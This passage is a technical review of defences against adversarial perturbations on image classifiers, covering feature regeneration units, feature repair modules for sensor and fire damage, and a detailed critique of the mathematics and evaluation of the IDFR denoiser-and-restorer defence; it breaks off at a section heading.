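Borkar and colleagues tested on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with new patterns at a budget of 10. The table gives accuracy in per cent. A borrowed pattern is one computed for another network, and the last two columns use the borrowed pattern that reduced the repaired network's accuracy most.

| Network | Clean | Own pattern, no defence | Own pattern, repaired | Borrowed pattern, no defence | Borrowed pattern, repaired |
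|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 56.4 | 10.9 | 54.2 | 43.1 | 45.7 |
| VGG-F | 58.4 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 68.6 | 26.0 | 65.3 | 47.2 | 63.7 |
| VGG-16 | 68.4 | 24.0 | 65.5 | 54.9 | 61.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0 | 27.0 | 76.1 | 62.6 | 76.3 |

Against patterns made for the same network, every repaired model came within about three and a half points of its clean accuracy. Patterns made for other networks are a better test of whether the units learned something general. ResNet-152 recovered just as well against these, but CaffeNet gained only 2.6 points against patterns made for VGG-16. Those patterns harm an undefended CaffeNet less than its own patterns do, but they harm the defended version more.

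For attacks of other types, the paper reports restoration accuracy, which is the accuracy on a set of half clean and half perturbed images divided by the accuracy on clean images alone. The clean half raises the score, so the undefended CaffeNet scores 0.596 although it classifies only 10.9% of perturbed images correctly. A network that misclassified every perturbed image but kept its accuracy on clean ones would score 0.5.

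Borkar and colleagues had trained the units only on patterns from the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They then tried them on patterns from NAG and GAP, which train a second network to generate perturbations, and from sPGD, which applies PGD steps to many images at once:

| Attack | Network | No defence | HGD | Adversarial training | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAG | CaffeNet | 0.670 | not tested | not tested | 0.840 |
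| GAP | ResNet-152 | 0.640 | 0.663 | 0.776 | 0.922 |
| sPGD | ResNet-152 | 0.671 | 0.932 | 0.775 | 0.976 |

The defence transfers partially to unseen attacks. If accuracy on clean images did not change, a score of 0.840 means that CaffeNet kept about 68% of its usual accuracy on images perturbed with NAG. The corresponding figure for ResNet-152 on images perturbed with sPGD is about 95%.

The comparison is a little unfair to adversarial training. Its score stayed between 0.775 and 0.778 against all five universal attacks in the ResNet-152 tests, which suggests that it would have made most of its errors on clean images too. The publicly released model used here had been trained against image-specific perturbations, which are harder to defend against.

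The units also worked against perturbations larger than those they were trained on. At a budget of 25, where people can see the pattern, the repaired CaffeNet scored 0.854. The best of the other defences tested scored 0.526, barely above the undefended network's 0.519.

Sun and colleagues later tested selective feature regeneration against targeted universal perturbations, which push every image towards a class the attacker chooses. The attack succeeded on an average of only 1.1% of images, and accuracy on clean images fell by 2.2 points. But accuracy on perturbed images was only 46.8%. For about half of the images, the units stopped the network from predicting the attacker's class without restoring the correct prediction, so the attack success rate alone would overstate how well the repair worked. However, Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival method that fine-tunes the whole network,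 which reached 69.3% in their tests, and most of their networks were not ones that Borkar and colleagues had used.

### Why a fixed pattern is easier to repair

At the first layer, the case for a learned repair is almost a matter of algebra. A convolution is linear, so for filter m

W_m ∗ (x + v) − W_m ∗ x = W_m ∗ v

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so before the first non-linear function, a universal perturbation adds the same map to a channel for every image (except where pixels hit the limits of 0 or 255). A module trained on thousands of different images with this disturbance can learn to recognise and remove it. With an image-specific attack, v changes with x, so there is no single map to learn.

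An attacker can choose from many universal patterns, but they seem to have a good deal in common. For each image in a sample, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the direction of the shortest path across CaffeNet's decision boundary. These directions were far more alike than random ones would be. A random vector built from their 100 main directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length drawn from the whole image space, which has about 150,000 dimensions. If most effective patterns draw on so few directions, units that learn to suppress those directions will also weaken patterns they weren't trained on. Borkar and colleagues explain the transfer between networks this way.

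The disturbance becomes less regular with depth, since each non-linear function mixes it with the content of the image, and it also comes to dominate the network's response. Sun and colleagues measured this dominance with the entropy of each layer's activations, which is low when a few neurons account for most of the response. Clean and perturbed images had similar entropy in the early layers of a ResNet-50, but in the deep layers the perturbed images had much lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation fed to the network on its own. The perturbation's dominance in deep layers favours an early repair, and two units near the start of GoogLeNet were enough for a restoration accuracy of 97%.

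A fixed pattern also helps the defender because it isn't adapted to the restorer. In the tests so far, the attacker computed v for the undefended network and never updated it. This advantage comes from the test setup, since an attacker who learns of the defence can compute a new pattern.

### When the attacker computes a new pattern

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already tested a simple defence against universal perturbations. They fine-tuned VGG-F on images carrying patterns from a pool of 10, then computed a new pattern for the fine-tuned network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. When they repeated the procedure with a fresh pool, the rate rose to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

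Borkar and colleagues ran a similar test on CaffeNet, giving the attacker the gradients of both the network and the regeneration units. Against the undefended network, the attack reached its target fooling rate of 85% in less than two passes through its training images. It reached 87% against the Perturbation Rectifying Network, an earlier input denoiser for universal perturbations, but never exceeded 42% in 600 passes against the regeneration units. The regeneration units performed much better than the fine-tuned VGG-F, though the networks and the amount of training differ.

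The 42% figure is for a strengthened version of the defence. After the normal training, Borkar and colleagues computed new patterns against the defended network and trained the units on those too. The paper gives no corresponding figure for the version in the tables above, which was trained without this extra step. For ResNet-152, they trained the units on sPGD patterns aimed at both the undefended and the defended network. Accuracy was then 73.1% under a further sPGD attack on the whole system, compared with 79% on clean images.

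Another test assumes an attacker who knows the method but has no access to the defended model. This attacker computes perturbations on a defended CaffeNet or ResNet-152 and uses them against defended versions of three other networks, which scored between 0.889 and 0.963 in restoration accuracy. This test is milder than Carlini and Wagner's, because their limited-knowledge attacker would train a copy of the same network.

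In the sPGD test, HGD kept 68.9% accuracy even though the attacker had its gradients and a budget of 10. When Athalye and Carlini attacked HGD one image at a time, they reduced its accuracy to 0% with a budget of 4. The classifiers differed, but a gap this wide suggests that having to use one pattern for all images severely handicaps an attacker. Some of the regeneration units' robustness must also come from this handicap. Borkar and colleagues report no image-specific attack on their units, which are differentiable and so open to the method that defeated HGD.

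Universal attacks have also advanced. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods produce weaker perturbations than they could because they optimise against a network with fixed weights. Their method varies both the model and the data during optimisation.

### Damage that no attacker chose

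Bad weather and faulty sensors also damage features, but they don't adapt to a repair module as an attacker can. In September 2026, two groups described modules that resemble regeneration units in their basic design. Each module adds a small trainable correction, through a skip connection, to a network whose weights stay frozen.

In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) add repair modules to detectors that find cars by combining camera images with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. They place the modules where the detector reads each sensor's features and multiply every correction by a scale factor that starts at zero, so the detector behaves exactly as before when training begins. Like Borkar and colleagues, they train the modules on the detector's ordinary task loss. Across 20 types of corruption at five levels of severity, including snow, fog and sensor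 noise, the modules raised a frozen detector's average precision from 73.65 to 77.01 out of 100.

*Feature Recovery for Object Understanding After Irreversible Fire Damage* (Tiwari, Stoica et al., 2026) describes a Feature Recovery Module that learns from pairs of images of the same object intact and burnt. Its loss pulls the features of the burnt object towards those of the intact one, which makes it closer to HGD's feature-guided loss. On synthetic scenes of fire damage, the module raised the mean average precision of a frozen object detector from 0.338 to 0.442. Fine-tuning the detector itself raised it to 0.572, so the module is mainly attractive to someone who can't or doesn't want to retrain the detector.

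Neither kind of damage repeats as exactly as a universal perturbation; two burnt chairs, for example, char in different places. But wood chars and plastic melts in broadly similar ways across objects, so the module can learn how these changes affect the features. It still needs some trace of the original. Thai and colleagues' modules gave no benefit when the LiDAR signal disappeared completely.

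## A feature restorer trained on convex combinations

Borkar and colleagues used convex combinations to turn 25 universal perturbations into 2,000. Li and colleagues at Xidian University mixed embeddings instead. Their defence, IDFR, cleans the image with a denoiser and then repairs the embedding with a restorer. They train the restorer on weighted averages of damaged and intact embeddings. They report that IDFR outperformed seven other defences.

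Li and colleagues describe the restorer as "based on the convex hull optimization", but the repaired feature doesn't have to lie inside a hull. The convex combinations only determine the inputs used in training, and the mathematics linking them to the hull contains several errors.

### A second module to clean up after the first

A denoiser alters every image it processes, including clean ones, so the network misclassifies some clean images that it would otherwise have got right. Li and colleagues call this a "secondary disaster" and argue that earlier defences ignored it. In attacked images, the denoiser leaves some noise behind, and this noise grows inside the encoder. The restorer has to deal with both the damage to clean images and the remaining noise in attacked ones.

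The denoiser is a U-Net with nine convolutional layers. Li and colleagues train it on attacked images and, to keep it from overfitting to strong attacks, on clean images with added Gaussian noise. They generate the attacks once, before training, so none of them is adapted to the defence. The loss is the target network's classification loss on the cleaned image, as in the class-label-guided version of HGD.

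The problem's formal statement requires the cleaned image to stay within ε of the attacked one, but the training loss has no term to enforce this. The denoiser can therefore change the image by any amount that helps classification. The denoiser guided by class labels lowered accuracy on clean images the most among those Liao and colleagues tested, so the choice of denoiser loss may cause some of the damage that IDFR's restorer has to repair.

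### Six layers between the encoder and the head

An image passes through the denoiser, the encoder, the restorer and the head, in that order. The encoder and head keep their original weights. The embedding is a vector of 512 numbers, and the restorer takes it through six fully connected layers, in which every output depends on all the inputs:

512 → 256 → 128 → 32 → 128 → 256 → 512

A ReLU follows each layer, including the last. The module has about 337,000 parameters, compared with roughly 11 million in ResNet-18, one of the networks it protects. *Harnessing adversarial examples via input denoising and hidden information restoring* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper by four of IDFR's six authors, calls this part of the system "hidden information restoring".

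Li and colleagues apply the restorer to the embedding because it is much smaller than the image. An ImageNet photograph at the size they used consists of 150,528 numbers. The drawback is that the leftover noise passes through every encoder layer that could magnify it before reaching the restorer.

The paper calls the restorer a U-Net, but its layer sizes don't allow for side connections like the denoiser's. In the denoiser, these connections widen the input to later layers. The sixth layer, for example, receives 192 channels, 64 from the third layer and 128 from the fifth. In the restorer, each layer's input is exactly as wide as the previous layer's output. Unless there are connections that the paper doesn't mention, everything the restorer passes on has to fit into the 32 numbers in the middle.

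That is more than enough to encode one of ten classes, but much of the other detail in the embedding will probably be lost. Li and colleagues had rejected an ordinary autoencoder for the denoiser because its bottleneck might hold back fine detail. The bottleneck also makes it harder to leave undamaged embeddings unchanged, because the restorer has no skip connection like the regeneration unit's and must rebuild every embedding.

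These layer sizes suit VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Li and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 and Inception v3, which normally produce embeddings of 2,048 numbers, but the paper gives no restorer sizes for these two networks.

### From two losses to one

To prepare the training data, Li and colleagues run images through the trained denoiser and the encoder, then check the head's prediction. For each class, the correctly classified embeddings form a sound set, S, and the misclassified ones form a damaged set, D. D contains embeddings of clean images that the denoiser spoiled, attacked images that it failed to clean, and presumably a few images that the network would have misclassified anyway.

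Write h_s for a sound embedding, h_d for a damaged one and F for the restorer. Let ℓ(z) be the cross-entropy loss when the head receives the feature z, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class. The paper's Equation 5 is the obvious loss for the restorer:

L = Σ ℓ(F(h_d)) + Σ ℓ(F(h_s))

The sum over damaged embeddings rewards the restorer for repairing them, and the sum over sound embeddings penalises it for harming them. The two sums match the two conditions that Borkar and colleagues set for a restorer, with the correct class as the only measure of success.

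Li and colleagues do not train on this loss. They say that they want the restorer to generalise better, and they replace it with Equation 6:

L = Σ ℓ(F(α·h_s + (1 − α)·h_d)), with α between 0 and 1

Their Algorithm 2 trains the restorer as follows:

1. Take a sound embedding and a damaged one.
2. Draw α at random between 0 and 1.
3. Mix the two embeddings with weights α and 1 − α.
4. Pass the mixture through the restorer and the head, and compute the loss for the correct class.
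5. Update the restorer's weights with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent.

Training runs for 80 passes through the data. If α is 0.3, the input is 30% sound and 70% damaged, and the restorer should still produce a feature that the head assigns to the correct class. The loss uses a single label for both embeddings, so they must belong to the same class. The paper doesn't state whether they also come from the same photograph, so the mixture could be a partly repaired version of one cat's embedding or a blend of the embeddings of two different cats.

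In use, the restorer receives a damaged embedding without a sound partner, which corresponds to α = 0. Training rarely comes close to this case, because only one draw in ten gives the damaged embedding more than 90% of the weight. If each pair comes up once per pass, it gets about eight such draws over all of training. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017), which inspired this step, draws the weight from a Beta distribution, which can favour values near 0 and 1. With the parameter of 0.2 used there for some ImageNet networks, about a third of the draws would give the damaged embedding more than 90%. Using this distribution would have been an easy way to make the training inputs more like the ones the restorer has to repair.

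### A hull made only of line segments

Li and colleagues define the convex hull correctly, but their Equation 4 gives the wrong formula for the hull of the sound and damaged embeddings together:

Co(S ∪ D) = { α·h_s + (1 − α)·h_d }, for all h_s in S, all h_d in D and all α between 0 and 1

This formula covers only the line segments between one sound embedding and one damaged embedding, which usually make up a tiny part of the hull. For example, suppose S contains (0, 0) and (4, 0), and D contains only (2, 3). The hull is a solid triangle, but Equation 4 gives just two of its sides. It misses every point inside the triangle, such as (2, 1), the average of the three corners.

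The formula becomes correct if h_s can be any point in the hull of S and h_d any point in the hull of D. The point (2, 0) is halfway between the two sound points, and (2, 1) is a third of the way from (2, 0) to (2, 3). In training, this would mean averaging several sound embeddings and several damaged ones before mixing the results. This might not be worth doing, since Zhang and colleagues found in early mixup experiments that mixing three or more images at a time took more computation and gave no further gain.

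The paper's only theorem, that averages of points in a hull stay in the hull, just restates what "convex" means. The proof's base case, with two points, relies on Equation 4, but the theorem is false for the set that equation describes. In the example, (0.67, 1) and (3.33, 1) are in that set, but their midpoint, (2, 1), is not. The theorem is true of the real hull, but for a reason the proof doesn't use.

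Despite this, the algorithm can still run. It draws pairs of points and mixes them, so it trains the restorer on the line segments between them, whatever the paper calls the union of those segments.

### What a low loss on mixtures implies

The step from Equation 5 to Equation 6 is a more serious problem. Replacing one loss with the other requires knowing how the loss at a mixture relates to the losses at its two endpoints. Li and colleagues argue that convex optimisation theory allows the replacement because both sets of embeddings lie in the hull, but this only describes where the inputs are.

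For a much simpler restorer, there is such a relation. Suppose that F is affine, meaning that it multiplies the embedding by a matrix and adds a constant, and that the head is linear. The cross-entropy loss is then a convex function of the embedding, so its graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them:

ℓ(F(α·h_s + (1 − α)·h_d)) ≤ α·ℓ(F(h_s)) + (1 − α)·ℓ(F(h_d))

Low losses at both endpoints guarantee a low loss on their mixture. IDFR trains on mixtures but has to work at the damaged endpoint, so it needs a low loss on mixtures to guarantee a low loss at that endpoint.

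The loss on a mixture of two embeddings can be much lower than the average of their separate losses, as an example with two classes shows. Let the margin m be the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one, so that the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose that after restoration a sound embedding has a margin of +4 and a damaged one has a margin of −2. Their losses are 0.018 and 2.127, which average 1.07. An even mixture has a margin of +1 and a loss of 0.31. The head classifies the mixture correctly, giving the right class a probability of 73%, but it gives that class only 12% for the damaged embedding alone.

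Drawing α at random doesn't remove the problem. The table compares this starting point with two improvements, which raise the margin of either the sound embedding or the damaged embedding by 4. An affine restorer could make either improvement.

| Sound margin | Damaged margin | Equation 5 loss | Equation 6 loss, averaged over α |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −2 | 2.15 | 0.58 |
| +8 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.35 |
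| +4 | +2 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Raising the sound margin to +8 does not repair the damaged embedding, and Equation 5 hardly changes. Equation 6 still falls by 40%, because a stronger sound embedding moves more of the mixtures to the correct side. A sound margin of +33 would lower Equation 6 to 0.10 with the damaged embedding still at −2, so a low value doesn't prove that repair has happened. Training on mixtures does push towards repair, though, because repairing the damaged embedding lowers Equation 6 much more than strengthening the sound one by the same margin.

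The actual restorer has six layers with ReLUs, so even the inequality may fail. Let t run from −1 at the damaged embedding to +1 at the sound one, and suppose the restorer produces a margin of 5|t| − 2, which takes only two ReLU units. Both ends then have a margin of +3 and a loss of 0.05, while the midpoint has a margin of −2 and a loss of 2.13. A network of this kind can therefore do well at both ends but badly in the middle, or do well on average along the line but badly at the ends.

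A weaker reason for optimism is that a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, so a restorer that works well on mixtures with 1% sound content will normally work on the damaged embedding itself. Measuring the loss at α = 0 would check this. The paper's accuracy tests measure performance on unmixed embeddings, but the training loss doesn't.

### No hull around the output

Embeddings are mixed only during training. Afterwards, the restorer receives a single embedding h and returns F(h). It stores no sound embeddings to average, and no later step moves its output into a hull. A new embedding may lie outside the hull of the training embeddings. Even if it lies inside, F is a general non-linear function and may map it to a point outside.

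The layers limit the output in two ways, but neither keeps it near the sound embeddings. The final ReLU prevents negative numbers. Because the output depends on only 32 numbers in the middle, all possible outputs lie on a surface of at most 32 dimensions within the 512-dimensional space.

The loss may even push restored features away from the clean features. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, even after the head classifies the feature correctly. If the head has no bias terms, doubling a feature doubles its margin, so doubling a feature with a margin of +4 raises the margin to +8 and cuts the loss from 0.018 to 0.0003. A restorer can therefore lower its loss by producing features larger than any the encoder produces. HGD's feature-guided loss would penalise this, but Equations 5 and 6 contain no comparison with the clean features.

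"Restoration" is also a questionable name for this procedure. In networks like ResNet-18, the head is a single linear layer, so the restorer and head together form a seven-layer classifier of embeddings. Li and colleagues train the first six layers with class labels. The same procedure could be described as fitting a new, deeper head to the denoised images while keeping the old last layer. The new head may well be more accurate, but not necessarily because it has recovered anything from the clean image. Regeneration units also train on class labels, but those placed early in a network have to produce features that many fixed layers can use. Almost any output from the restorer will do if it gives the correct class a large enough margin in the single linear layer.

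Li and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by training a fresh classifier of similar size on the same embeddings, without the old last layer, and comparing its accuracy with IDFR's. They instead compare the denoiser alone with the denoiser and restorer together, which shows whether the extra layers help but not why.

To confine the repaired feature to a hull, a designer has to build the constraint into the output, for example by replacing each feature with a weighted average of known ones. Other defences do this, but IDFR does not.

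### The case for training on mixtures

Equation 6 makes more sense as a form of mixup than as a consequence of convex geometry. Ordinary training adds up the loss only at the training examples, which, as *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) points out, puts no weight on the regions between them. Vicinal risk minimisation fills these gaps by training on points drawn from a neighbourhood of each example. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) treats mixup and its variants as instances of this principle, and IDFR's restorer fits the same description. The neighbourhood of a damaged embedding consists of the lines from it to sound embeddings of the same class. On this view, Equation 6 is a different training objective that doesn't have to follow from Equation 5, and only experiments can show whether it is a better one.

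Training a feature restorer on convex combinations of clean and damaged embeddings may help it repair partly damaged ones, which a weak attack or a nearly successful denoiser may leave. A restorer trained only on the two extremes could behave erratically between them. Zhang and colleagues observed something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They tested each network on blends of two images and counted a miss when its prediction matched neither image's class. The network trained with mixup made fewer misses than the ordinary one, and its gradients between training images were smaller.

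Mixing also makes better use of scarce data. Suppose a class has 4,500 sound embeddings and 500 damaged ones. Nine-tenths of the terms in Equation 5 would then come from embeddings that need no repair. Pairing every sound embedding with every damaged one gives 2.25 million combinations, each containing some damage. For a module with 337,000 parameters, this could reduce overfitting to the few damaged examples.

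IDFR's mixtures may also be better suited to countering adversarial damage than mixup's. Mixup makes a network smoother along the lines between ordinary images, but an attacker doesn't have to follow those lines. In the mixup paper's tests on ImageNet, with ResNet-101 and a budget of 4, mixup lowered the error rate under one-step FGSM from 90.7% to 75.2%. Under ten steps of iterative FGSM, it made almost no difference (99.6% against 99.9%). If IDFR's sound and damaged embeddings come from the same photograph, the line between them follows a displacement caused by an attack, so the restorer trains along a relevant direction, though only for the attacks in its training set.

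Published results on similar mixing are less encouraging. Unlike ordinary mixup, IDFR mixes only within a class and keeps a single label. Zhang and colleagues found that this restriction removed the benefit of mixup. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had a test error of 5.18% with ordinary training, 4.24% with mixup and 5.23% with mixing of random same-class images. Mixing across all classes just before the final pooling and linear layers, close to where IDFR operates, gave 5.15%. Each figure is the better of two regularisation settings.

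*Manifold Mixup* (2018) is more favourable to mixing in hidden layers. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training to zero loss on mixed hidden states flattens each class's representations, so that they vary in fewer directions. This requires the layers that produce the representations to change during training, but IDFR's encoder is frozen, so training does not change the embeddings that the restorer receives.

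DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Dataset Augmentation in Feature Space*, came closer to IDFR's set-up in a study of speech data, where they mixed fixed features and trained only a small classifier on them. They used an autoencoder to turn recordings of spoken Arabic digits into feature vectors, then added artificial vectors to the training set. Without these additions, the classifier's test error was 1.36%. Adding averages of random vectors from the same class raised it to 1.82%, and adding averages of close neighbours from the same class raised it to 1.57%. Extrapolation cut it to 0.74%. This method starts from one vector and moves away from a neighbour by half the distance between the two, so the new point lies beyond the end of the line joining them. DeVries and Taylor think that averages resemble the existing data too closely to teach the classifier much.

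None of these experiments involved damaged features, so they don't settle the question for IDFR. Averaging two sound vectors of the same class may add nothing new, while averaging a sound vector with a damaged one produces a kind of input that the training set lacks. Training one restorer on Equation 5 and another on Equation 6 would test this directly, but Li and colleagues report no such comparison. DeVries and Taylor's result also suggests a third version, with α below zero. Its training inputs would lie past the damaged embedding, on the side away from the sound one, where a stronger attack might move the embedding.

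## What the experiments with input denoising and feature restoring show

IDFR does well in the tests that Li and colleagues report. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with BIM at ε = 8, it raises accuracy from 22.6% to 85.6%, and it lowers accuracy on clean images by only half a point. Nearly all of the gain seems to come from the denoiser, because the restorer adds only one or two points in most tests. None of the attacks accounted for either module, and several results fail basic checks for a sound robustness test. The experiments support the claim that IDFR recovers the right class after familiar attacks on an undefended network, but not that it withstands an attacker who knows about it.

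### The set-up and the main results

Li and colleagues protected VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set of photographs with 100 classes), and ResNet-50 and Inception v3 on a subset of ImageNet. The attacks were FGSM, C&W and BIM, at budgets of 4, 8 and 16 on the CIFAR datasets and 16 on ImageNet. Six of the seven defences used for comparison clean or simplify the image before classification. The seventh, Fast AT, is a form of adversarial training that needs less computation because it uses single-step attacks from random starting points. The comparison does not include HGD, the method most similar to IDFR's denoiser.

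The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, at budgets of 4, 8 and 16. "Target" marks attacks that used the gradients of the undefended target network ("white-box" in the paper), and "Other" marks attacks that used a different network ("black-box"). The paper doesn't name the network in the white-box tests, but its clean accuracy of 92.6% matches that of VGG-16, which the black-box rows also use.

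| Attack | Gradients from | No defence | IDFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | target | 53.2 / 37.1 / 16.4 | 86.8 / 84.4 / 78.1 |
| C&W | target | 62.5 / 53.9 / 44.6 | 88.2 / 86.8 / 86.5 |
| BIM | target | 54.7 / 22.6 / 9.5 | 87.6 / 85.6 / 82.8 |
| FGSM | other | 80.3 / 64.6 / 46.1 | 89.7 / 86.8 / 73.8 |
| C&W | other | 83.5 / 77.0 / 69.3 | 91.9 / 90.9 / 90.6 |
| BIM | other | 82.7 / 57.1 / 30.9 | 90.4 / 91.7 / 88.6 |

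On clean images, IDFR's accuracy was 92.1% in the white-box tests and 91.2% in the black-box tests. Most of the other defences lost much more accuracy. ComDefend, which compresses and rebuilds each image, scored 85.7% and 85.2%.

The results on larger problems look similar. Under black-box BIM at ε = 16, IDFR raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 28.2% to 73.3% and ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 36.7% to 67.9%. On ImageNet, it beat ComDefend by only 0.4 to 2.6 points. The paper describes an ImageNet set of 30,000 images, but the training, validation and test sets add up to 40,000. If some of the test images were also in the training set, the ImageNet accuracies are too high.

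Li and colleagues also claim that both modules can move from one target network to another, but they report no test of this.

### What the restorer adds

Li and colleagues tested the denoiser with and without the restorer to separate the effects of the two modules. They used ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, again with perturbation budgets of 4, 8 and 16.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Denoiser | Denoiser and restorer | Restorer's gain |
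|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 52.7 / 44.0 / 34.0 | 86.7 / 90.5 / 92.2 | 88.3 / 91.5 / 93.4 | 1.6 / 1.0 / 1.2 |
| SVHN, FGSM | 52.1 / 40.0 / 27.4 | 92.6 / 95.3 / 96.1 | 93.5 / 96.2 / 97.4 | 0.9 / 0.9 / 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 17.1 / 14.2 / 9.0 | 81.8 / 82.1 / 73.2 | 85.0 / 85.2 / 90.0 | 3.2 / 3.1 / 16.8 |
| SVHN, C&W | 37.1 / 17.2 / 9.5 | 95.8 / 93.5 / 94.6 | 96.2 / 94.8 / 95.7 | 0.4 / 1.3 / 1.1 |

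The denoiser alone adds between 34 and 85 points. The restorer adds between 0.4 and 3.2 points in eleven of the twelve tests and 16.8 in the other, with a median of 1.25. That one test accounts for just over half of the restorer's total gain across all twelve. The paper summarises the gain as "0.4% to 16.8%", which is accurate but doesn't show that the upper figure is an outlier.

The outlier is hard to interpret. When the C&W budget rises from 8 to 16, the denoiser's accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops by 8.9 points, while the full system's accuracy rises by 4.8. Perhaps the restorer is most useful where the denoiser fails badly, since it removed 63% of the denoiser's errors in this test, compared with 10% to 33% in the others. But the denoiser's error rate was already about 18% at the two smaller budgets, and the restorer removed only about a sixth of those errors. The paper gives no error bars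 or repeated training runs, so the 16.8-point gain could reflect a training run that happened to produce an unusually weak denoiser or an unusually strong restorer.

The gains are small, but all twelve are positive. A gain of one percentage point on the 7,000 CIFAR-10 test images means 70 more correct answers. Chance variation in the choice of test images probably wouldn't produce a gain that large, but retraining the same modules might shift the accuracy by a similar amount.

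A bigger gap in the ablation is the lack of clean images. Li and colleagues justified the restorer largely on the grounds that denoising damages clean images. To show that the restorer repairs this damage, they would need clean accuracy with and without it, but they report it only for the full system. IDFR loses half a point on clean images in the white-box tests. The restorer may have prevented a larger loss, or the denoiser may have done little harm.

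The ablation also does not include a restorer trained without mixing, so the gain of about a point could come entirely from adding six trainable layers.

### Attacks that never met the defence

In IDFR's white-box tests, the attacker computed gradients through the encoder and head but not the denoiser or restorer, which makes these oblivious attacks in this report's terms. The paper reports no adaptive attack.

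*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) had provided a checklist for testing defences more than two years earlier. It says that trying to break a defence with adaptive attacks is the most important part of any paper that proposes one, and that tests against non-adaptive attacks are "of very limited utility". The attacker should have access to the complete defence, from the raw image to the final class. For IDFR, that means taking gradients through the denoiser, encoder, restorer and head together.

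Li and colleagues argue, much as Liao and colleagues did, that white-box attacks are unlikely in practice. But Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle to these defences. Under this long-standing rule in security, a system should remain safe when everything about it is public except a small secret, such as a key. They accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. IDFR's weights are a poor secret because replacing them means training the denoiser for 100 passes through the data and the restorer for another 80. An attacker who knows the method could also train a copy and attack that.

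*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists non-adaptive testing among six faults that can make an attack fail against a weak defence. An attack that leaves out part of the defence is a transfer attack, with the bare network standing in for the protected one. The paper's check for this fault flags every image that fools the bare network but not the protected one. Under white-box BIM at ε = 8, the bare network classifies 22.6% of images correctly and IDFR classifies 85.6% correctly, so the check would flag at least 63% of the test images. A flag doesn't prove that the defence is weak, but it means the attack needs repeating on the whole system. The problem was common, and the paper cites 13 defences, all published after the 2019 checklist, whose designers had overestimated their robustness.

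Oblivious testing also distorts the comparison with adversarial training. Fast AT retrains the network and adds no extra module, so an attack on the network is an attack on the whole defence. Fast AT seems to have faced such an attack in the white-box tests, because its accuracy under BIM at ε = 8 was 41.9% there, against 90.8% for VGG-16 in the black-box tests. If so, the attacker knew the whole defence when Fast AT scored 41.9%, but knew nothing about IDFR when it scored 85.6%.

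IDFR would be useful against a truly oblivious attacker. Someone who downloads an ordinary VGG-16, runs BIM on it and submits the resulting images will usually fail if IDFR is in place. This also holds for attacks made on other networks and across several datasets.

Even among oblivious attacks, the tests cover only a narrow range. The only attacks the paper mentions for its fixed training set are the three it also uses for testing. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the training attacks is likely to overestimate robustness. They also regard near-identical attacks as poor evidence of generality, a concern that applies to FGSM and BIM because BIM is FGSM repeated in smaller steps. IDFR was not tested against any gradient-free attack, such as the Square Attack in AutoAttack.

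### Results that a working attack should not produce

Carlini and colleagues recommend several sanity tests that can reveal faults in an evaluation from its results alone. A larger perturbation budget should never make an attack less successful, because the attacker could still choose a smaller change. An iterative attack should beat a single-step one, and an attacker with access to the target should beat one without it. Failing these tests usually means that something is wrong with the attack, though an evaluation can pass them and still be unsound.

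IDFR's results break all three rules. White-box FGSM, a single-step attack, lowers IDFR's accuracy more at every budget than BIM and C&W do with 20 iterations. A fairly innocent explanation is that an oblivious attack on IDFR is in effect a transfer attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that multi-step attacks transfer somewhat less well between models than single-step ones.

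That explanation doesn't cover the undefended network, where FGSM also beats C&W at every budget. At ε = 16, FGSM leaves 16.4% of images correctly classified and C&W leaves 44.6%. BIM also looks weak. It leaves the undefended network with 22.6% accuracy at ε = 8, whereas Zhang, Liu and colleagues reduced a VGG-16's accuracy on the same dataset to 0.1% with only ten steps of PGD.

The step size may be part of the problem. Li and colleagues used 0.03 for both iterative attacks without stating the scale. Pixel values presumably run from 0 to 1, because on a 0–255 scale twenty such steps could move a pixel by at most 0.6, and the three budgets would have given the same results. If so, each step is 7.65 on the 0–255 scale. At ε = 4, a step of that size moves a pixel almost from one end of its permitted range to the other, so the attack can't make fine adjustments. Carlini and colleagues suggest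 that attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 generally need up to 100 or 1,000 iterations with a step of 1.

Access to the target also has an inconsistent effect. At ε = 16, FGSM leaves IDFR with 78.1% accuracy when its gradients come from the target and 73.8% when they come from another network. The paper describes the attacks in the ablation as black-box, but C&W cuts the undefended ResNet-50 to 17.1% at ε = 4, while white-box C&W in the main results leaves VGG-16 at 62.5%. Either the two networks differ greatly in how easily C&W fools them, or Li and colleagues ran the attack differently in the two experiments.

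#### Accuracy that rises with the budget

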